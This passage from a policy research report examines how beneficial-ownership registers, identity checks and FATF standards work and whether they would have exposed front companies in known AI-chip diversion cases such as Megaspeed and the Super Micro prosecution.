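| Offer of extra money | 381 | 14.2% | 6.0% | 49.9% |

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that a consultant who looked corrupt was about as likely to get an anonymous company as one who looked harmless. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

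Findley and colleagues conclude that money weakened compliance, and offering a premium did reduce requests for certified documents by about a quarter. But the share of agents who wanted no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0% (23 offers in 381 emails). With so few offers the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that openly offering extra money made a fully anonymous company easier to get, and Doyle might have done better by seeming like an ordinary customer.

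Agents in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found lower compliance in OECD countries, using data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries. In several countries that regulate formation agents, nearly all the agents who replied asked for identity documents, so regulation can evidently make private businesses carry out at least this basic check on their customers.

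*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of approaches, and offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The pool of agents had changed, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of new transparency laws. The experiment could not detect any benefit from the new ownership registers, because it scored agents on the documents they requested.

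These results probably understate how easily a well-funded buyer can hide. The invented consultants wanted a company without providing identification. Doyle doesn't need that, because Reid can send a certified copy of her own passport, and the agent would have counted as fully compliant in the experiment.

### Trusts and overseas companies that own British property

Since 2022, most foreign companies that own British land have had to register with Companies House and name their beneficial owners. Researchers can test compliance unusually well by checking which companies on the Land Registry's list of property holders in England and Wales are missing from the ownership register.

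A study by LSE, the University of Warwick and the Centre for Public Data looked at 152,000 properties soon after the rules took effect. The University of Warwick's *Catch me if you can* (2023) reports that 109,000 of them had no published information about their real owners. Even law enforcement did not know who really owned 54,000 of these, because the company had either not registered (15,000) or left out essential information (39,000). Officials apparently had information about the remaining 55,000 or so that the public could not see. LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) attributes the gaps overwhelmingly to flaws in the register's design.

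Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) used a different method and found that the real owner was hidden in 44% of cases. Trusts were the largest cause, with 21% of the overseas owners naming only a trustee, who holds assets for other people's benefit. Another 10% claimed to have no beneficial owner, 8% had not registered, and 5% named a foreign company. Tax Policy Associates believes most of the entries naming only a trustee are unlawful, but accepts that some owners have a defensible legal position.

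In Tax Policy Associates' figures, non-registration fell from 9% for purchases up to 2022 to 1% for those in 2025, probably because conveyancers and lenders now insist on registration. Over the same period, claims to have no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%. Tax Policy Associates suggests that weak enforcement has emboldened people to make false statements. The total hidden share across its four categories fell from about 45% for purchases up to 2022 to 31% for 2024, then rose to 36% for 2025, which still left disclosure higher than before the rules.

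More expensive homes show a similar pattern. In *Hiding Property Ownership Through Offshore Structures*, Surak and Inkley (2026) examined 6,120 homes held by overseas entities and worth more than £1 million each. They found a named owner for 52%, while layers of companies and trusts still obscured the owners of 28%. They count the 52% as a success for the new register.

Doyle could copy these structures by putting Calder's shares into a Jersey trust with a professional trustee. But the property studies can't show how many owners have done something simpler and named a nominee. Tax Policy Associates counts a property as properly disclosed when the entry names an individual who appears to be the owner, and it has no access to private agreements behind that name. A property with a convincing nominee would therefore be counted in the 56% that it considers properly disclosed.

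### What the British identity check proves

Britain began compulsory identity checks on 18 November 2025. New directors must pass one before their company can form, and people with significant control must do so within 14 days of formation. Existing directors and owners had staggered deadlines over the following year.

Owners can verify their identity through the UK government's online service or an authorised agent. Companies House says the online service accepts a biometric passport from any country, so an owner living abroad can use it. An agent collects the person's name, date of birth, home address and a year's address history. Software then tests the security features of a photo identity document, or a trained person examines two documents. The agent must also compare the person's face with the photograph and, in a remote check, make sure the person is real. Companies House requires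 agents to keep the evidence for seven years.

Someone who passes identity verification gets a personal code to use for every role they hold, as Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains. If Reid were the declared owner of 20 companies that each ordered two servers, the code would link all 20 to her, even if their filings spelled her name differently.

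Compliance was slow at first. By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control had reported a verified identity, according to official figures cited in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The 12 million figure is for appointments, and one person may hold several.

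Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. It adds that identity checks do not yet cover limited partnerships, corporate directors or the officers of companies that control other companies. The maximum fine is £2,000, but Companies House can also seek prosecution or disqualification. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

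Identity checks have already improved the data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The register used to include a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven", and the checks should make it much harder to register a company under an invented name or a stolen identity.

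None of this establishes who owns Calder. Reid would pass because the check doesn't cover how she paid for the shares, who receives the profits, or whether she has signed a nominee agreement. To find Doyle, an official would need that agreement, a bank record, a message containing his instructions, or Reid's testimony. The compliance rate therefore shows how many companies have verified their people, but not how many of those people are standing in for someone else.

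The check does give investigators someone to question. Reid may talk, especially if she faces prosecution for a false filing. A wealthy buyer can reduce that risk by choosing a nominee who lives beyond the reach of British police, or one who has never met Doyle and knows only an intermediary.

### Whether public scrutiny makes registers more accurate

Campaigners argue that an open register becomes more accurate because thousands of outsiders can find its errors. Their best example is OpenLux, an investigation into Luxembourg companies that used the country's register while it was open to the public. Transparency International EU's *OpenLux demonstrates the value of open beneficial ownership registers* notes that users could search by company but not by owner. The French newspaper Le Monde got around this limit by copying records on more than 260,000 companies into its own database, which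 it examined with OCCRP and other partners (Transparency International's *Not so open Lux*).

The copy showed that a year after the register opened, barely half of Luxembourg's companies and a fifth of its investment funds had declared an owner, according to OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg*. Agence Europe puts the number of active entities at 140,165. OCCRP also found that the authorities rarely enforced the penalties for not filing. Luxembourg's officials could have counted the missing entries themselves, but the failure became public only when outsiders reported it.

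Opening the register may also have changed behaviour. Transparency International EU reports that in 2020, the year after the register began, Luxembourg removed more companies than it created for the first time in its history. Some owners probably closed companies to avoid disclosure, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and the comparison has no control group. Even if every closure was a response to the register, the owners may have moved to another country. OpenLux could not test whether the declared owners were the real ones, except where reporters had other evidence, so a careful front buyer with a plausible nominee would probably have gone undetected.

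British experience is less encouraging for the campaigners. The Companies House register had been open for years, and users searched it 16 billion times in 2025, according to Spotlight on Corruption. Yet researchers were still finding companies with 41 impossible owners. False claims to have no beneficial owner also seem to have become more common in the overseas register, although anyone can read it. Outsiders found these problems, but only the registrar could fix them or punish the people responsible.

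Supporters of restricted access reply that authorities and obliged entities can find the same errors, and there is some evidence for this. Zambia's registrar gave Open Ownership anonymised records, and the comparison still revealed hundreds of thousands of companies with no ownership entry. The 75,000 British corrections came from official identity checks. Banks can also compare register entries with what their customers have told them, report discrepancies, and see payments that the public cannot. If Tarn paid Calder in advance, Calder's bank would have a better lead than any reader of the register.

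But people who have better information may not use it. The agents in Global Shell Games were private gatekeepers, and many ignored obvious warning signs. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who said in 2019 that banks' preventative measures had "a 100% failure rate". Lewis was exaggerating for effect, but his complaint was that banks completed the forms without considering the risk, and a bank that does this would accept a nominee with correct documents.

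No study in this group compares similar registers with and without public access, so the size of any effect on accuracy is unknown. The evidence does suggest that analysing a whole register and penalising bad filings matter more than how many people can look up a single entry. Public access is most useful as a check on the registrar, as it was in Luxembourg. It is less likely to expose Calder, because reporters tend to look for politicians and known criminals, and an obscure hosting company owned by Anna Reid gives them no reason to investigate.

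Evidence that registers help investigators comes mainly from individual successes. Transparency International's *The uses and impact of beneficial ownership information* (2023) concludes that authorities, obliged entities and the public can all use registers effectively, depending on access, search functions and data quality. Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership data use* found that users need a minimum level of accuracy to draw conclusions with confidence. Neither gives a success rate against people who prepare for an investigation. A false entry can still help investigators who can find the person it names and get them to talk, but a seller deciding whether to ship 40 servers cannot compel that person to answer.

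## Why some ownership registers last and others are reversed

The EU rule that anyone could read ownership registers lasted about four years. Most American companies had a duty to report their owners for less than 15 months. Britain's register has been open to everyone since 2016, and the government is still adding to it. A treaty limiting AI development could need ownership records for decades, so it matters why these registers fared so differently.

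### Four parts of durability

A register's durability has four parts, and a court or government can take away one and leave the others alone.

Registers get new entries because companies are legally required to report their owners. If that requirement ends, the old entries remain but go out of date as people buy, sell and close companies. Public access lets anyone read an entry without giving a reason, and ending that access doesn't change the entries.

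Police, tax offices and similar bodies can lose the right to search a register while it still holds the entries companies have filed, including those of companies that no longer exist. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) describes state financial regulators as cut off from the American database, and gives the example of an Illinois agency that asked for access in October 2026.

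The EU and US reversals removed almost entirely different parts of their registers. The EU Court ended public access but left in place the duty to report, the authorities' access and the stored data. The US Treasury removed the duty to report for nearly every company and plans to delete most of the stored data. The US register was never public, and federal agencies may still search whatever data is left. The US reversal is much worse for compute controls run by officials. An official in the EU can still look up an EU company like Calder Hosting and may find Martin Doyle's name, while an American official who looks up a new Delaware company will find nothing.

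### Britain and its islands

Britain has kept all four parts, despite the faults in its data. It is also giving the public more access to information about trusts, which can hide an owner behind a professional trustee. Macfarlanes' *UK beneficial ownership registers* describes this change for two registers, one for overseas companies that own land and one for trusts. UK Government (2026), a ministerial letter to a parliamentary committee, explains that people must apply to see the information and mentions a wider review of asset ownership led by Baroness Hodge. If Doyle put Calder's shares into a trust and had the right to direct the trustee, British law would already require Calder to name Doyle.

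Britain has had less success with its overseas territories, such as Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands, and with the Crown dependencies of Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. These jurisdictions largely govern themselves and run their own company registers.

A 2018 Act of Parliament required the British government to draft an order imposing public registers on any overseas territory that did not create one voluntarily. Transparency International UK's *UK Government must act now* reports that the territories committed to public registers in 2020 and that Britain expected all the registers to be running by December 2023, but that in November 2024 five territories instead promised access for people with a legitimate interest. According to the same group's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy*, those five undertook to provide as much access as possible while protecting privacy under their own constitutions.

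All three Crown dependencies promised public registers in 2019, then paused the plans because of the EU court case and said they would follow the EU's approach. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) found that none had legitimate-interest access working by 10 July 2026, the deadline for EU states, or by late November.

| Place | Original promise | State in early December 2026 |
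|---|---|---|
| Britain | Public register from 2016 | Open to everyone |
| British Virgin Islands | Public register by the end of 2023 | Access on application since 1 April 2026 |
| Cayman Islands | Public register by the end of 2023 | Access on application, for an annual fee of CI$250 |
| Bermuda | Public register by the end of 2023 | Access on application |
| Guernsey | Public register, promised in 2019 | Framework announced on 18 November 2026 |
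| Jersey and the Isle of Man | Public registers, promised in 2019 | Consultations held, access not yet in force |

Access on application can be limited to a few groups. The British Virgin Islands accept requests from journalists, academics and civil society groups if they can show a reason connected with financial crime, according to BVI News' *BVI launches 'Legitimate Interest Access' regime*. The law firm Maples confirms in *BVI Beneficial Ownership* (2026) that the register remains closed to the public. The Cayman rules also give access to professional counterparties, Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports.

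Bermuda's rules would suit a chip seller best. Under the Government of Bermuda's *Legitimate Interest Access*, someone likely to do business with a company can apply for access, and preventing proliferation financing (the funding of weapons of mass destruction) counts as a legitimate interest. The EU's legitimate-interest test doesn't mention proliferation financing. A distributor worried that its servers might support a foreign weapons programme could give that reason in Bermuda without describing it as a concern about money laundering.

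The Crown dependencies propose to accept applications only from journalists, civil society organisations and firms that sell digital customer checks, so the distributor could not apply itself. They also do not plan to disclose former owners or the date on which someone became an owner. A reporter who learned of a shipment two years late could see the company's current owners but not who owned it at the time of the shipment.

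Britain has begun to press harder for its own officials to have access to ownership registers. Uma Kumaran, a foreign office minister, said in an answer published on 30 November that fully public registers remain the ultimate aim but that legitimate-interest access is an acceptable step (UK Parliament, *British Virgin Islands*, 2026). Kumaran expects the overseas territories to make concrete progress on giving British authorities direct access before a summit on illicit finance in 2027. Fox (2026) calls this a firm directive in *UK demands direct access to OTs’ ownership registers*. Guernsey has already agreed to give British law enforcement direct access, according to *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (Guernsey Press, 2026).

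VinciWorks' *Transparency in the British Overseas Territories* cites a March 2026 parliamentary briefing, according to which only a few territories had fully public registers. Some EU registers are still open, but the Estonian and Bulgarian governments intend to restrict theirs.

A register can lose its public access before it opens, as New York's did. The bill that became the state's LLC Transparency Act promised a searchable public database, but legislators had removed the database by the time the law took effect in January 2026, according to *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (Medina, 2026). Medina also reports that governments enacted only a handful of the reforms they promised in response to the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak about offshore wealth.

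### What Recommendation 24 requires

Recommendation 24, one of FATF's 40 standards for its members, is the closest thing to an international rule on ownership registers. FATF strengthened it in March 2022 and published guidance a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023).

Under FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24*, countries should require each company to hold adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about its beneficial owners and give it to the authorities promptly. A public body should also hold this information in a register, unless the country uses another mechanism that gives authorities equally efficient access.

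The Recommendation therefore supports a duty on companies and access for authorities, but it makes the central register optional and does not require public access. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* argues that the Recommendation comes close to mandating registers, because it is hard to see what other mechanism could deliver the same results. Even so, a government that dislikes registers can argue for using an alternative mechanism.

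FATF's assessors visit a country, rate both its laws and their results, and publish a report. A country with serious weaknesses goes into "enhanced follow-up", in which FATF monitors its progress more closely. FATF also keeps a list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, often called the grey list. FATF cannot fine a country or annul its laws.

This process has reached the United States twice in ten years. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in access to ownership information. In March 2024, almost three months after companies began reporting to FinCEN, FATF raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024)).

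The latest FATF evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, assessed measures as they stood during a visit that March, when the interim exemption was already in force (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the report at length, gives the results. The United States is now only partially compliant with Recommendation 24, and the effectiveness of its work on ownership transparency is rated "Low", as it was in 2016. The assessors found that the United States had not shown that its narrowed reporting scheme was proportionate to the risks. They also noted that FinCEN does not check the information it still receives.

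The drop from "largely" to "partially" compliant may somewhat overstate the change. The International Bar Association's *Tracking FATF compliance in North America* explains that the current round of evaluations uses a newer method, so FATF may not have judged the country in the same way in 2024 and 2026. But Pycraft quotes the assessors' criticism of the exemption directly, so the new method cannot explain the whole drop.

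FATF otherwise considers the American system mature and highly capable, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026), and the Treasury stressed this in its announcement on 6 November. A separate OECD review in June had also found the United States only partially compliant on making ownership information available (Pinner, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*, 2026).

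FATF has put the United States in enhanced follow-up and given it three years to act. It wants federal authorities to be able to obtain accurate and timely ownership information on domestic companies, and it wants the Treasury to end the exemption for US persons who own foreign companies. As worded, the request on domestic companies could be met by something other than a FinCEN register.

There is little reason to think that enhanced follow-up alone will bring the register back. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) was already the seventh enhanced follow-up report on the United States since the 2016 evaluation. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act during those years, and FATF's criticism may have helped its supporters. But the Treasury introduced the exemption a year before the assessors arrived. It made the exemption permanent in August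 2026, after they had left and before FATF's members adopted their report, even though a bad rating was almost certain.

Smaller countries may respond more readily to FATF pressure, because a government that depends on foreign banks has more to fear from FATF's disapproval than one whose currency those banks need. *Beneficial Ownership Reporting in Barbados* (Haynes, 2026), for example, presents the country's reporting as partly an effort to align with international standards.

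### Courts, costs and exemption powers

Privacy rights enforced by judges explain the EU reversal well, because the Court annulled a rule that the EU's own institutions had defended. Privacy explains much less of what happened in the United States, where an appeals court upheld the Act and the Treasury acted when no nationwide order prevented enforcement. According to Pycraft, FinCEN cited privacy and information security as reasons for deleting old reports, but no court had ordered the deletion.

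Outside the EU, the ruling seems to have been partly an excuse. Transparency International UK's *Legitimate interest access* observes that the ruling directly affected only the EU but had consequences around the world. It did not bind Britain or the Crown dependencies. Britain left its register open, but the dependencies cited the case when they shelved plans to open theirs.

Money may be a better explanation for the islands. Transparency International UK's *Overseas Territories miss another critical deadline* points out that the British Virgin Islands have the largest company register of any overseas territory and that their public finances depend heavily on the industry around it. St Helena, which is not a major financial centre, has launched a register intended for the public. The comparison involves few places, and the territories do have privacy protections in their constitutions. Still,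 a government that depends on company fees has a strong reason to interpret those protections broadly.

GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) confirms that the official reason for the US reversal was cost. Millions of small firms noticed that they had to file a new form or face penalties. The benefits would have gone to investigators, and to victims of fraud who might never have known that a register had helped them. Small-business groups therefore had members ready to complain, and no equally large group was ready to defend the register.

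Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Britain has put a similar duty on millions of small companies for a decade. The British duty may have lasted partly because it is more convenient. British companies report their owners to the registrar they already deal with and confirm the details once a year. American companies, which register with a state, had to send a separate report to a federal agency that most had never dealt with.

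The British register also has many more users who would miss it, because anyone can search it, whereas the American one was closed to the public. Congress expected banks to be the main private users, and *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a database they had hoped to use for customer checks. Losing a tool they only expected to be useful gave banks less reason to lobby than losing one they relied on every day would have. However, having many public users did not protect the EU registers in court.

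The exemption power in the American Act let the Treasury act quickly, without returning to Congress. The power did not supply the motive, and the Treasury could have done much of the damage by not enforcing the Act. But companies would then still have been legally required to report their owners, and a later Treasury could have started enforcing that requirement with another announcement. Exempting companies removed the requirement itself, which made the reversal more complete and more likely to outlast the officials who ordered it.

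The most obvious explanation for the American reversal is that the register depended on one administration. The Act became law over President Trump's veto, as Morrison Foerster notes, and his second administration removed most of its content. This explanation doesn't fit the EU, where no change of government preceded the ruling. The British register has survived several changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, although a government with a parliamentary majority could have repealed it.

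A strong legal power to impose public registers does little to make them last if ministers don't want to use it. Parliament gave the British government such a power over its territories in 2018, but successive governments have preferred to negotiate.

Of these explanations, a motive combined with a body that can act alone best fits the two big reversals. The EU Court could strike down public access without persuading any legislature, and the US Treasury could exempt domestic companies with the written agreement of two other departments in the same administration. Britain's register has also had critics, but neither a court nor a minister acting alone has removed it.

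### What has survived

The American statute still stands, and no court has held that the Treasury must leave domestic companies exempt. Law360 reported that opponents of the Act kept asking the Supreme Court to strike down the whole law, so they evidently doubt the exemption will last.

Authorities' access has been the most durable part of ownership registers in Europe. The EU Court never questioned it, and the 2024 directive confirmed it. In the Crown dependencies, domestic authorities and regulated businesses can already see ownership information, but journalists are still waiting for access. In Guernsey and the overseas territories, British officials are gaining access or demanding it, while public registers remain a distant aim.

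This is encouraging for a control regime that relies on export-control officers, provided that national law counts them among the authorities, but less so for one that relies on sellers, reporters or foreign inspectors. The American case also shows that a right of access is of little use once companies stop filing.

### Making a reversal harder

A legislature could start by limiting the power to exempt companies. It could let a minister exempt only narrow classes of company, make any larger exemption expire after a year unless legislators renew it, or require a vote before an exemption removes more than a small share of the companies covered. Under any of these rules, the Treasury could not have kept domestic companies out of the register permanently without Congress.

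Attaching the ownership report to a filing that companies already make would reduce their costs and their resentment. Giving banks, police forces and tax offices early access would create users who would be worse off if the register were closed. These measures help against political opposition but not against privacy challenges, where collecting less data and restricting access to it work better.

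The law should also set how long the government must keep each report. The Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to retain ownership information for at least five years after a company terminates, according to Randall. The states suing the Treasury argue that an exempt company has not terminated, so FinCEN must keep its records. That seems the more natural reading, but requiring FinCEN to keep every report for a fixed period, regardless of later exemptions, would have left much less room for dispute.

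Registers are also more likely to last if no single official controls all the copies. Each EU member state holds its own register, so no single decision in Brussels could erase them all. FinCEN, by contrast, keeps all the American reports in one database.

Copies held by outsiders can also preserve data. Closing Luxembourg's register did not delete the copy that Le Monde had made. But uncontrolled copying was one of the EU Court's main objections to public access. A sealed copy in a national archive, which investigators could open with a judge's permission, would preserve ownership history with much less intrusion on privacy.

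### Why deletion is harder to undo than an exemption

A future Treasury could end the exemption with a new rule. Companies that still existed would then report their current owners, and within a year or two the register might be nearly as full as before. But it would never include companies formed and dissolved during the exemption, and the number of those grows each year the exemption lasts.

Deletion also removes the record of past ownership. According to Pycraft, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption of March 2025, a firmer figure than the roughly 13 million implied by FinCEN's cost estimates. Once those reports are gone, a new rule could make surviving companies name their owners again, but investigators would have no record from the time to check a company's account of who owned it in 2024.

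Even a false report is useful as evidence. Suppose an American version of Calder named Anna Reid as its beneficial owner in 2024, and in 2028 an investigator finds her private agreement with Doyle. The old report would help prove that Calder had lied, and its date would show when. If FinCEN had deleted the report, Calder could claim that it had named Doyle all along.

FinCEN cannot destroy the old reports on its own, because federal law prohibits agencies from destroying government records without approval from the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. FinCEN has asked for that approval. The Archives published the request in October 2026 under the title "Exempt Beneficial Ownership Information Reports" and took comments until 30 November. Pycraft had found no public decision by 1 December. The Archivist or the court in Oregon could therefore still stop the disposal.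 FATF's three-year roadmap does not cover it.

The case for deletion is reasonable. Many commenters on the interim rule asked for it, and a database of identity documents belonging to people who no longer have to report is an attractive target for thieves. The reports will also become less useful for checking current owners. But FinCEN could meet most of the security concern by deleting the images and numbers of identity documents and moving the names, company details and filing dates to an offline archive. A later government could still delete the archive if it thought even this was too intrusive, but it could not restore records deleted under the present plan.

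## What ownership records would have shown in known cases of front companies buying AI chips

A register is useful against front buyers only if the owners it names lead to the party behind the purchase. Known cases of chip diversion offer a way to check this. In each case, the question is whether a register would have identified the hidden party before delivery if it had held complete and truthful entries for the buyer and every company above it on the day of the order, and if the seller and export officials could have read them immediately.

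This test favors registers because it assumes that nominees tell the truth, no companies are exempt and registrars act quickly. The facts of the cases are also uncertain. Most come from prosecutors or reporters, and only two of the people accused in the main cases have admitted guilt.

### Owners and end users

Ownership records show who owns a company, who may not be the end user of the chips it buys. A trading company can keep the same owner for ten years and sell to a different customer every week. The end user can also change after delivery, when servers move to another warehouse or another tenant. None of these changes would alter the company's entry in an ownership register.

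Singapore's government ran into this problem in early 2025, while investigating servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) quotes the minister K. Shanmugam as saying that he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. Even a complete and accurate ownership record for the Malaysian recipient would have shown him who owned it, but not whether the servers had been sent elsewhere. Singapore charged three men with fraud-related offences, and one of them, Wei, is contesting all his charges, according to Singapore Law Watch.

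The name of the buyer's owner reveals the hidden party if that party is the owner, or if the owner has a traceable tie to that party, as Martin Doyle has to Tarn Research. Otherwise, the name only gives investigators someone to question.

### Shell companies with known owners

Despite its name, Janford Realtor LLC of Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). In November 2025 they charged four people with using the company to send Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleges that the four falsified paperwork, created fake contracts and misled the authorities.

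*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Janford allegedly received $3.89 million by wire from Chinese accounts and exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stepped in before it could ship 50 newer H200 chips.

Faisal describes two of the accused, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, as partners. If they owned Janford, a truthful register entry would have named Ho, a US citizen living in Tampa, and Li, a Chinese national living in California, but not the customers in China who sent the money. A seller might have asked more questions after seeing Li's nationality, but many honest American companies have Chinese owners. It was stranger that a property company wanted data-centre chips, and a seller could have noticed that from the name on the order.

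Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global LLC from Missouri City, Texas. Faisal reports that the company bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and moved about $160 million of restricted hardware. Prosecutors describe it as a shell with almost no assets or business premises. Hsu's guilty plea is one of two that Faisal counts across the four main criminal cases.

Hsu's operation concealed what the goods were and where they were going. The export papers described the chips as adapter modules or computer servers. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse in the Houston case and replaced with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

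Like Calder Hosting, Hao Global was a shell company that bought millions of dollars' worth of chips, but nothing in Faisal's account suggests that Hsu used a nominee. A perfect register would have given the supplier Hsu's name but no information about the chips' intended recipients. Faisal does not explain what first drew investigators to either company.

### Trading companies as intermediaries

Earthmade Computer, of City of Industry, California, resold servers and advertised them on its website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. Lui's connection with the company was not secret. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a caller to Earthmade reached a recorded greeting in which a man's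 voice said "Greg".

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought more than $300 million of restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that named permissible end users. In one transaction, according to Kovar, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another participant later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. An FBI official has said that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but this and the other claims about the case remain allegations.

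A perfect register would have listed Lui, whom Earthmade's suppliers could presumably have identified anyway. The payments were more revealing, because Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. Shipping companies have little reason to pay a server reseller that much. Investigators could have looked up who owned the two companies, which might have led them to China, but they would have needed the bank records first.

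Prosecutors have not named the buyer in the largest case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls the buyer "Company-1" and places it in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

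Prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order, and that false records presented Company-1 as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

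An ownership entry for Company-1 would probably not have identified the hidden parties, because they were its customers and needed no shares in it to take delivery. The entry would have helped if one of them owned Company-1, but the Justice Department's announcement does not mention its owners. Two of the accused worked for the seller and, if the charges are true, already knew where the servers were going. The compliance staff they allegedly deceived had checked more than paperwork. EconoTimes reports that the staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say they were looking at non-working replicas.

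The Justice Department's published evidence largely concerns the goods. For example, warehouse cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection.

In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people of presenting Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in a Thai company's name in October 2023. With a register, the seller could have identified the Thai company's owners and called them to ask about the order. This would have worked only if the owners had not agreed to lend the company's name.

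### Megaspeed and the question of a hidden owner

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the one major case in which a hidden owner might be the central fact. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it. No charges were public on 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

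Megaspeed has had three recorded owners. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, owned by the Chinese gaming company 7Road, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In March 2023, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, became the owner, and the business was renamed Megaspeed. That November, Huang's company sold it to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

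The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, and that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. Nvidia checked and concluded that a company based outside China owned all of Megaspeed, "with no China shareholders", and the company records supported that conclusion.

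Nobody has publicly established whether Tan owns Swiftdata for himself or as someone else's nominee. If he is a nominee, a truthful register entry would have named the person instructing him, and that name could have stopped the sales if the person acted for a Chinese company. If Tan is the real owner, even a perfect register would only have confirmed what Nvidia already believed.

The filings may not give the full picture. The New York Times found that Swiftdata's address led to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. In April 2026 Swiftdata registered a different address, a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for more than four years. The firm's co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Many honest companies use a borrowed or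 virtual address, so these findings are only a reason to investigate.

The filings and the US government also give different impressions of who ran the business. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that Alice Huang left the company on 10 November 2023, the day Tan became a director. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say agents who inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 interviewed "CEO Alice Huang". Both accounts may be accurate, because a chief executive need not be a director or an owner. But a seller who relied on the list of directors would have thought she had been gone for 19 months. A truthful entry in an ownership register would have included her only if her influence met the legal test for control. According to a headline in The Straits Times, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had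 committed offences relating to Megaspeed.

Liang reports that Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and that its liabilities also reached almost $3 billion. Whoever lent, prepaid or otherwise supplied that money had far more at stake than the shareholder. Ownership registers record shares and control, so they would not list an ordinary lender.

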